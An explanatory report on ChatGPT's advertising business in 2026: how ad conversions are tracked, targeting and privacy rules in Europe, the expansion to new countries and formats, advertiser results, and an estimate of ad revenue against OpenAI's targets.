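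By then, small and medium-sized businesses had become a "material share" of OpenAI's ad business. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August and more than 100,000 in October. The October figure includes every advertiser that had run a campaign since February, including those that had stopped. Far fewer advertise at any one time. PPC Land reported that Adthena, a search advertising firm, found 7,378 advertisers in ChatGPT during one week in July.

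### How a sale is traced to an ad

OpenAI explains its tracking in two guides, OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel* and OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*. An invented purchase shows how it works.

Dana asks ChatGPT on her phone why her basil keeps dying. Below the answer, she sees an ad from a small garden shop for a $60 self-watering planter. When she taps the ad, OpenAI charges the shop $3.

The address of the page that opens ends in oppref, a long code that identifies Dana's click. OpenAI's pixel, which the shop has installed on its website, reads the code and saves it for 30 days in a cookie, a small file in Dana's browser. Dana looks at the planter, then leaves the site.

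Four days later she types in the shop's address and buys the planter. The pixel sends OpenAI a record of the order with the price, the time and the saved code. OpenAI matches the code to her click and credits the ad with a $60 sale, which the shop can see in Ads Manager within a day or two.

The shop also sends the order to OpenAI from its own server, through the Conversions API. This works even if Dana's browser blocks the pixel, but the server doesn't collect the click code automatically, so the shop has to capture and send it. Both records carry the same ID, and OpenAI keeps only the one that arrives first, so it doesn't count the sale twice.

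If Dana buys the planter on her laptop instead, the cookie is on a different device. But she types her email address at the checkout, and the pixel can turn it into a hash, a scrambled string that is always the same for a given address. OpenAI can then try to match the hash, presumably to the address on her ChatGPT account. On August 17, OpenAI switched on automatic collection of these hashes for existing pixels, unless advertisers opted out.

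If she uses a different email address, OpenAI may still count the sale, because it uses patterns in the sales it can trace to estimate which others came from ads. It doesn't publish what share of its reported conversions are estimates.

### Why the count is uncertain

If Dana sees the ad, doesn't tap it, and buys the planter within a day, OpenAI can record the sale as a view-through conversion. It began reporting these conversions to some advertisers in August but keeps them out of its main conversion total, and they don't affect bids or bills. PPC Land called this approach cautious. Many other platforms feed such sales into their automated bidding, which makes ads look more effective than a count of clicks would.

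Other sales can be counted twice. If Dana taps the ChatGPT ad and later returns to the shop through a Google ad, OpenAI and Google can each claim credit for selling the same planter.

OpenAI can also miss sales that its ads caused. AdExchanger reported that Lifesight, a measurement company that also advertises in ChatGPT, found that ChatGPT conversations without ads lead people to a brand's website weeks or even months later. If ads work the same way, some sales will come after the period in which OpenAI credits sales to a click. PPC Land found a 30-day period in a screenshot of Ads Manager, but OpenAI hasn't published a standard length.

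Even perfect tracking wouldn't show whether Dana would have bought the planter anyway. To estimate how many sales an ad caused, an advertiser has to compare people who could see it with similar people who couldn't. One way is a geographic experiment, in which the advertiser runs ads in some areas but not others. If two similar cities each have sales of 100 planters a week, and sales rise to 110 only in the city with ads, the ads produced about ten sales a week, regardless of how many the pixel recorded.

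OpenAI said in October that it was exploring such experiments with the measurement companies Haus, Measured and WorkMagic, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

### Targeting, and what became of the January promises

Dana's ad depended mainly on her question about basil. According to OpenAI's August 31 description, it might also use her wider ChatGPT activity, such as an earlier chat about furnishing a balcony, depending on the country and her settings. The garden shop could limit its ads to certain places or upload a product feed, a catalog from which the system picks items to advertise.

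Advertisers can also upload lists of people, such as past customers, to create custom audiences. PPC Land reported that OpenAI blocks lists that match fewer than 25,000 users. This minimum limits narrow targeting, which OpenAI had promised in February to prevent, but a small garden shop probably can't use the feature as a result.

Advertisers can write a "context hint" describing the conversations they want. Scott Ensign of the agency Butler/Till complained to AdExchanger that OpenAI gave almost no instructions for writing one, beyond telling advertisers not to enter only keywords.

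The table compares OpenAI's January and February commitments with its practice by the autumn.

| Commitment or rule at the start | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | OpenAI repeats the promise; outsiders still can't check it |
| Ads are labeled and separate from answers | Still the rule, though ads can now appear while ChatGPT makes an image |
| Advertisers do not see chats | Still the rule, but advertisers now send OpenAI data about their customers |
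| No ads on Plus, Pro and Enterprise | Unchanged |
| Only logged-in adults see ads | Logged-out US users can see them too |
| The most relevant ad appears first | Bids and budgets also count |

The first four were promises, and OpenAI appears to have kept them. The last two described how the test worked, so changing them broke no promise. But OpenAI knows less about visitors without an account, so showing ads to logged-out users, as Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported in May, makes it harder to keep ads away from children.

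The privacy promise covers only the information OpenAI gives advertisers. Advertisers can still give OpenAI information, and through the pixel the company can learn what people look at and buy on other websites. According to its guide, OpenAI doesn't currently use this data to personalize ads for individual users. It already lets websites opt out in case it starts.

OpenAI still restricts ads in sensitive conversations, but the restrictions are hard to define. It excluded health topics in February, and in October it promoted results from WeightWatchers, an advertiser that sells weight-loss programs. OpenAI could show WeightWatchers ads under recipes without breaking the rule, though many people who ask for low-calorie recipes are asking partly about their health.

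### The expansion abroad

By August 11, OpenAI had launched ads in the US and eight other countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the largest expansion until then, to all 27 members of the European Union (EU) and to Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. With the nine existing markets, these 31 countries made 40.

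Some sources say "over 40" countries and others say 89 because they describe different months. OpenAI said "over 40" on August 31, the day it opened Ads Manager to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. In early September it listed 52 countries with self-service access: the earlier 40, India, and 11 in the Middle East and North Africa. Israel was not among them, as CTech's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $1 billion* had noted.

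The total reached 63 countries later that month. On October 21 OpenAI added 26 more, for a total of 89, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information gave the new total as 83, but its own figures of 63 and 26 add up to 89.

Fourteen of the 26 new markets are in Latin America, including Argentina and Colombia. Others include Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Meta earns much less per user in regions like these than in North America, so OpenAI's new markets will probably add less revenue than one would expect from their number.

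Ads can also be rare at first in a newly opened market. OpenAI launched ads in the UK on June 6, but Adthena found none in the 169,560 ChatGPT results it collected there that month.

### Consent in Europe and questions in Washington

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, which people must actively give and can withdraw. Another is legitimate interest, which doesn't require asking people first but is easier to challenge.

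In June OpenAI planned to show ads in the EU only to people who had opted in, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules*. The privacy policy it posted on August 14 was looser. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, describes three options for people on the Free and Go tiers:

| Option | What OpenAI uses to choose ads | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads | Account details, past chats, activity in ChatGPT and device information | Consent |
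| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day and type of device | Legitimate interest |
| No ads, with extra limits on use | – | Not described |

A person who refuses personalization can therefore still see ads. OpenAI should lose less revenue from such refusals than Meta would, because OpenAI can still match an ad to what the person is asking about.

OpenAI may keep people's ad data for up to 30 days after they delete it, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*.

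Shops that use the pixel must also manage visitors' consent. The pixel is set to send data by default, unless the website turns this off first or the pixel detects that the visitor has already refused. A European shop that installs it without changing that setting could break the law.

The EU has also classified ChatGPT as a large search engine because it has 159 million users there, according to Doroshenko, of the Ukrainian technology site gagadget. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, such services must assess the risks they pose, pay for independent audits and publish an archive of their ads. The archive must list who paid for each ad, the main targeting criteria and how many people the ad reached. It could give outsiders their first broad view of ChatGPT's ads that doesn't depend on OpenAI's announcements.

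The US response has been limited to questions. In January Senator Ed Markey wrote to Altman and the heads of six other technology companies, warning that ads in chatbots could exploit users' emotional attachment to them. He asked how OpenAI would prevent ads from targeting conversations about health, mental health or politics, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). OpenAI had already excluded those topics from its test, but Markey's letter doesn't oblige it to keep excluding them.

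### New formats

On September 16 OpenAI announced that it was testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that act for advertisers. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with one, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Willison had noticed a similar advertiser's chat in OpenAI's January mock-up.

Sponsored Agents could be valuable because a chatbot can persuade people in ways that an ad below an answer can't, as the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers doesn't obviously limit what a sponsored agent can recommend.

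OpenAI planned to start testing image ads in the US in October. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows the ads appearing while ChatGPT generates a picture. OpenAI said they would be labeled and separate from the picture. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes the change as using the processing time between prompts.

Showing ads while users wait for an image lets OpenAI show more ads without crowding the answer. It could show one ad during the wait and another below the result. This would help with one of the hardest parts of meeting OpenAI's projection, showing each user enough ads. How much it adds depends on how often people make images and whether OpenAI extends the format to other waits.

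By October 30, OpenAI had also widened its standard ad and opened a beta of multi-image ads to all advertisers, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (Schwartz, 2026). It had extended its connection to Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, beyond the US.

### What advertisers got for their money

OpenAI's main example of success in August was an online retailer that made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on ads over 28 days. Whether that is profitable depends on the retailer's costs. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods and shipping, it has $1.20 left for each $1 spent on ads, a profit of 20 cents. If it keeps 25 cents, it has only 75 cents left and loses 25 cents.

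The hypothetical garden shop would struggle to get a threefold return. At $3 a click, if one in 20 people who click buys a $60 planter, the shop spends $60 on ads for each $60 sale. To match OpenAI's example, it would need an average order of $180 or customers who come back to buy more. At these prices, ads in ChatGPT suit companies that sell expensive products or subscriptions better than those that sell cheap goods.

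Agencies' accounts varied widely. Peter Jaffray of the Canadian agency Choice OMG ran a small campaign and got no interested buyers, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. About 0.6 percent of the ads led to a click, while Jaffray usually expects 2 percent from search ads. A small campaign can also fail by bad luck. If one click in 50 normally leads to a sale, 100 clicks will produce no sales about 13 percent of the time.

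Evan Engler, a search ad buyer at the agency Common Thread Collective, was much more positive about a new bidding option called Max Results. Engler wrote that it had given ChatGPT a higher click-through rate than Google or Meta across the agency's campaigns, though the amounts spent were very different. For one client, the click-through rate rose 108 percent on the first day, the CPM fell 17 percent and the cost per click was 19 percent below normal. These figures can't all be measured against the same baseline, because the first two imply a drop of about 60 percent in the cost per click. Jaffray asked whether the extra clicks had led to sales, and Engler didn't answer publicly.

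The Keyword described an earlier advertiser that spent only $7,500, or 3 percent of its $250,000 budget, over several weeks because it couldn't measure the results. OpenAI had not yet introduced its pixel for all advertisers, so the low spending is better evidence about the measurement tools than about whether the ads worked.

In October OpenAI published more specific results from its measurement partners. WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less to gain a customer through ChatGPT than it usually did through paid search. That figure depends on attribution, so it doesn't show how many of those customers would have joined anyway.

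WorkMagic's result for Dose, a wellness brand, is better evidence because WorkMagic estimated the purchases that the ads caused. It found a statistically significant increase in sales, with 67 percent of the extra purchases coming from new customers. But WorkMagic is an OpenAI partner, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. With more than 100,000 advertisers, a few successes are weak evidence of how the ads perform for a typical one.

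When AdExchanger asked buyers what would make them spend more, most wanted better measurement. Victor Batista of the agency Jellyfish wanted data on competitors, to judge whether a campaign was doing well. Rajeev Nair, a co-founder of Lifesight, wanted OpenAI to work with outside tools that measure the sales caused by ads. Ensign wanted a way to manage several advertisers in one place, which matters to agencies with dozens of clients.

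By October, OpenAI had begun to meet Nair's request through its work on geographic experiments, but Nair said Lifesight needs about six months of data to estimate how ads in ChatGPT affect sales through other channels. Until then, he expected advertisers to keep paying for the ads out of "test" budgets.

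## Results against the 2026 target, July to December 2026

In July 2026 several news sites reported that OpenAI would miss its advertising target by 90 percent, but they did not all mean the same target. TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) mistakenly said that OpenAI could fall 90 percent short of its 2026 goal of $2.5 billion, which would have left it with $250 million for the year. The forecast came from eMarketer, whose *ChatGPT ad revenues may fall 90% short of OpenAI’s 2030 target* is about US revenue in 2030.

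OpenAI will miss its 2026 target. It hasn't published its total ad revenue for the year, but an estimate based on the run rates it has announced since March is roughly $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, about a third of what it told investors to expect.

### What eMarketer's forecast counts

eMarketer expects US advertisers to spend less than $1 billion on chatbot ads in 2026 and $5.41 billion in 2030. Some reports left out the restriction to the US. TechSpot called the second figure global, and Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Appears to Be Missing Its Sales Goals by a Vast Margin*, described it as the whole market for chatbot advertising.

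eMarketer's forecast (2026) covers ads inside tools such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, whether advertisers pay for clicks, engagement or impressions. It leaves out ads in Google's AI Mode and beside its AI Overviews, which eMarketer counts as separate categories. Fast Company Middle East listed AI Mode among the chatbots, which makes the forecast look more pessimistic than it is.

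*US AI Advertising Forecast 2026* (Elliott, 2026) projects that US spending on all AI advertising will reach $68.25 billion in 2030, so chatbots would get about 8 percent of it. In 2026, more than 80 percent of the spending is for ads next to AI content, such as an ordinary search ad beside an AI Overview.

The 90 percent figure compares eMarketer's forecast of $5.41 billion in US chatbot ad spending with the US portion of OpenAI's projection, a step that most of the coverage left out. Elliott wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI expected about $50 billion of its 2030 ad revenue to come from the US, and that the entire US market would be a tenth of that, according to PPC Land's *Emarketer says US AI ad spend hits 68bn by 2030* (2026). Even if ChatGPT took all of the forecast spending, it would fall 89 percent short of $50 billion. The forecast is about 95 percent less than the full $100 billion.

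Elliott is pessimistic partly because a chatbot can't show as many ads as a page of search results. He calculated that chatbots would need an ad in nearly every commercial answer just to reach eMarketer's figures. He also expects the CPM to keep falling, from $60 at launch to about $15 in 2030. At $15, OpenAI would have to show each of 2.75 billion weekly users between six and seven ads a day to earn $100 billion. In mid-2025, the average weekly user sent fewer than four messages a day.

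He also thinks people will mostly use AI through Google's search engine and its AI tools, not through separate chatbots. eMarketer expects Google to start selling ads in Gemini in 2027, which would give ChatGPT another competitor for the $5.41 billion.

eMarketer bases its estimates on publishers' reported revenue, other firms' research and interviews with advertising executives. When it made this forecast in May, OpenAI had announced only one revenue figure, the $100 million run rate in March. The forecast for 2030 therefore relied heavily on judgment about how chatbots would develop.

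PPC Land reported that Barclays, the British bank, had published a far more optimistic forecast in April, of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $102 billion in 2030. The Information had published the same figures from OpenAI's documents five days earlier, so the forecast is weak evidence that anyone outside the company had reached the same conclusion.

Wilkins, citing Adweek, listed three conditions for OpenAI to earn $100 billion from advertising. Advertisers would have to move all their search and social media budgets to chatbots, OpenAI would have to beat Google and Meta at selling ads, and the chatbot ad market would have to become more than a hundred times larger. The first condition is much too strong, because OpenAI would need 6 or 7 percent of the world's ad spending in 2030.

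### From a $1 billion run rate to $3 billion

Wilkins wrote on July 20 that OpenAI was struggling to reach $1 billion. On August 31, OpenAI announced a run rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after showing its first ad. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach* (2026) quoted Elliott as saying that the company had built its ad business "with amazing speed." But he also said that with only four months left, OpenAI would find it "all but impossible" to earn $2.5 billion in 2026.

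Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) calculates that OpenAI would have to be making about $1 billion a month by the end of the year, a run rate of $12 billion, to meet its 2026 target. A run rate of $1 billion is about $83 million a month. If monthly revenue had climbed steadily to that level since January, OpenAI would have booked about $330 million in eight months. It would need the other $2.17 billion by the end of December, which means averaging more than $541 million a month after starting at $83 million.

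Digiday's figure of $330 million is probably too high, because OpenAI sold no ads before February 9 and its run rate was only $100 million in late March. Adjusting for this, OpenAI had booked about $175 million to $245 million in ad revenue by the end of August. To meet the 2026 target, it would have needed a year-end run rate of $12.5 billion to $13 billion.

OpenAI reached $2 billion in the autumn, after opening ad sales in dozens more countries. Friar gave that figure at an Axios conference on December 3, and said that ads had reached an annualized $3 billion on Cyber Monday, November 30. TechCrunch quoted her in an article that Ammon News republished as *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. She pointed out that the $3 billion figure came from a single day, "so I don't want to oversell it," and that it would take some time to become a steady run rate.

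| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | Same, per day |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | $100 million | $0.3 million |
| August 31 | $1 billion | $2.7 million |
| About early November | $2 billion | $5.5 million |
| November 30 (Cyber Monday only) | $3 billion | $8.2 million |

The date of the $2 billion figure is approximate. Friar said OpenAI had reached it less than a month earlier, and EconoTimes reported only that it was before the holiday period.

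OpenAI made about $8 million from ads on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. That was only $2.7 million more than on a day at the $2 billion pace, and less than half of the almost $18 million a day that Digiday calculated it needed to average from September to December.

Some of the increase from $2 billion to $3 billion was probably ordinary growth. If OpenAI's run rate reached $2 billion on November 10 and kept growing as it had since August, it would have been $2.3 billion to $2.4 billion by the end of the month. Cyber Monday revenue would then have been about a quarter to a third higher than on a normal day. But the early November figure may also include some holiday spending, since retailers start promotions well before Cyber Monday.

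Friar's $3 billion doesn't mean that OpenAI met its $2.5 billion target, because the target is for the whole of 2026 and revenue had come in at a much slower pace for most of the year.

### Estimating ad revenue for 2026

The four run rates allow a rough estimate of the year's revenue. Revenue for each period between two announcements is roughly the average run rate multiplied by the period's length in years. For example, ads ran for 45 days between February 9 and March 26, while the run rate rose from zero to $100 million. If it rose in a straight line, it averaged $50 million, and OpenAI earned $50 million × 45/365, or about $6 million.

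How much OpenAI earned in the later periods depends on how its revenue grew. Growth by the same percentage every day gives a lower average than straight-line growth, because more of the increase comes late. The low estimate in the table assumes constant percentage growth after March 26, with the run rate staying at $2 billion from November 10 to the end of the year. The high estimate assumes straight-line growth throughout, and that the Cyber Monday pace lasts for all of December.

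| Period in 2026 | Days | Run rate | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 26 | 45 | $0 to $100 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| March 26 to August 31 | 158 | $100 million to $1 billion | $169 million | $238 million |
| August 31 to November 10 | 71 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $281 million | $292 million |
| November 10 to December 31 | 51 | $2 billion, or rising to $3 billion | $279 million | $392 million |
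| Total | 325 | | $735 million | $928 million |

By this estimate, OpenAI will book between 29 and 37 percent of its $2.5 billion target. The high figure is unlikely because every day in December would have to match Cyber Monday. The low figure is a little too low because it includes no growth after early November. Revenue of around $800 million seems most likely.

Moving the date when OpenAI reached $2 billion ten days earlier or later changes the low total by only about $15 million. The meaning of the August figure is a larger uncertainty. Digiday described it as monthly revenue multiplied by 12. If so, $1 billion was the average pace for August, and OpenAI had passed it by the end of the month. Dating that pace to mid-August adds about $40 million to either total. If OpenAI instead based the figure on an unusually good day, the totals are too high.

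OpenAI could not plausibly reach its 2026 target in December. It had booked roughly $570 million to $670 million in advertising revenue by the end of November, so it would need more than $1.8 billion in the last month. That is about $60 million a day, more than seven times what it earned on Cyber Monday.

The estimate is about three times the $250 million implied by the mistaken reports in July, an amount OpenAI probably passed in September. But the estimate doesn't contradict eMarketer's actual forecast for 2026, that all chatbots together would earn less than $1 billion in the US. OpenAI earns revenue in many countries and hasn't said how much comes from the US. If three-quarters does, ChatGPT would account for $550 million to $700 million there, leaving at least $300 million under eMarketer's limit for Microsoft, Amazon and other companies.

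eMarketer's forecast for 2030 looks more doubtful. In early November, ChatGPT's ads worldwide were already running at 37 percent of the $5.41 billion that eMarketer expects all US chatbots to earn in 2030. Its forecast implies growth of a little over 50 percent a year from 2026, which would be a very sudden slowdown for a business whose run rate doubled in about ten weeks. eMarketer repeated the $5.41 billion after OpenAI's August announcement, however, and even a forecast five times as high would leave the US market at $27 billion, little more than half of the $50 billion Elliott says OpenAI expects.

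### What the shortfall means for 2027 and 2030

OpenAI's plan calls for $11 billion in ad revenue in 2027. That is 4.4 times the 2026 target of $2.5 billion, but 12 to 15 times the estimated ad revenue for 2026. To reach $100 billion in 2030, OpenAI would have to multiply its ad revenue by 3.2 to 3.4 every year for four years, compared with about 2.5 in the original plan.

Digiday started from the $1 billion run rate in August and calculated that OpenAI would have to grow at a similar rate, 216 percent a year, with revenue of about $3.2 billion in 2027, $10 billion in 2028 and $32 billion in 2029. This path is easier at first than OpenAI's own projection, but it leaves $68 billion of growth for 2030, more than Google and Meta together added in 2025.

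Comparing annual totals makes $11 billion in revenue in 2027 look somewhat harder to reach than it is, because OpenAI will start the year at a much higher pace than its 2026 average. If its run rate is between $2 billion and $3 billion in January and rises in a straight line, it would have to reach $19 billion to $20 billion by the end of December to produce that total.

The recent growth rate doesn't settle whether that is possible. OpenAI's run rate rose by $1 billion in about 71 days between August and November. If the run rate keeps rising by $1 billion every 71 days, OpenAI will book about $5.3 billion in 2027, roughly half its target. If the run rate instead keeps doubling every 71 days, it will pass $11 billion in May and OpenAI will book more than $30 billion over the year, a total nobody has forecast.

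Growth will probably be closer to the slower path. Between March and August the run rate doubled about every 48 days on average, so growth had already slowed in percentage terms, even though OpenAI was adding more dollars each month. Part of the autumn's growth came from holiday demand and new countries. Retailers usually cut advertising after the holidays, so OpenAI's run rate could fall in January even if the business is healthy. The February and March figures will be better evidence than Cyber Monday of how much advertisers want to spend on ChatGPT in an ordinary month.

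### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

Advertising revenue was still increasing after the rest of OpenAI's business had stopped growing. The company's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources. The table shows how the run rate reached that level.

| Date | OpenAI's total annualized run rate | Where the figure comes from |
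|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | The Information |
| End of February 2026 | $25 billion | The Information |
| End of June 2026 | about $29 billion | Calculated from Friar's reported growth rate |
| End of September 2026 | nearly $50 billion | *Financial Times* and The Information |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | *Wall Street Journal* |

The first two figures appear in The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports*. The June figure follows from Friar's statement, reported in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, that the run rate grew 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September. OpenAI told Fortune that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, which would explain much of that growth.

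Friar's statement may also explain the mistaken $70 billion figure that news outlets published in September. A source told The Information that one unnamed investor had tried to calculate the run rate from the 70 percent growth. An earlier report had put the run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, but that figure included sales through Microsoft's cloud service, from which OpenAI had stopped receiving revenue around April. Applying the growth rate to that figure would have made the result too high.

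Other accounts trace the figure to the attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, but they disagree about OpenAI's role. The *Financial Times* attributed the comparison to OpenAI's investors, while Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors at an event, according to Dina. The Information reported that the company did not dispute the figure when it came out.

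The correction caused further confusion because OpenAI was also forecasting a real run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of December. Bloomberg reported the forecast on October 9, the day after the September figure was corrected down to $50 billion. To meet it, OpenAI would have to increase its run rate by 40 percent in December.

The November run rate was about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal expectations, so the company must have planned for around $62 billion, leaving a gap of about $12 billion. Even if ads earned as much every day as on Cyber Monday, their revenue would equal only a quarter of that gap. Forlini reports that the *Wall Street Journal* attributed the shortfall at least partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released in November.

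A billing error may also have temporarily reduced revenue. An OpenAI employee wrote on November 25 that the company had mistakenly discounted GPT-6.2 for most users, which let subscribers use it more before they reached their limits. Ammon News reported that some of those subscribers may buy extra credits or move to more expensive plans now that OpenAI has fixed the error.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that the company was becoming more diversified. Advertising did grow rapidly, from 2 percent of a run rate of roughly $50 billion to 4 percent in about ten weeks. But OpenAI has projected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, according to EconoTimes. On the estimate above, ads will supply 2 to 3 percent of that, compared with 7 percent at $2.5 billion.

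OpenAI's shortfall in ad revenue is small compared with its spending. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, $20 billion more than it forecast early in the year. Its ad revenue will be about $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion below its projection, which accounts for less than a tenth of that increase, even if earning the missing revenue would have involved no costs.

OpenAI can afford to wait a while for its ads to grow. It has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Forlini, enough for almost three years at the current rate of spending. But OpenAI forecast that its cash burn would rise to $85 billion in 2028, and raising more money has become harder. In October it was seeking $30 billion from investors. By early December it had cut that to about $20 billion and lowered the valuation it was asking for, and it was still struggling to complete the round, according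 to the *Financial Times*.

OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Mills notes that investors in listed companies prefer actual revenue to annualized figures, and the gap between the two is unusually large for OpenAI's ads. Friar could truthfully mention a run rate of $3 billion in December, but OpenAI's accounts for 2026 will probably show less than a third of that in ad revenue.
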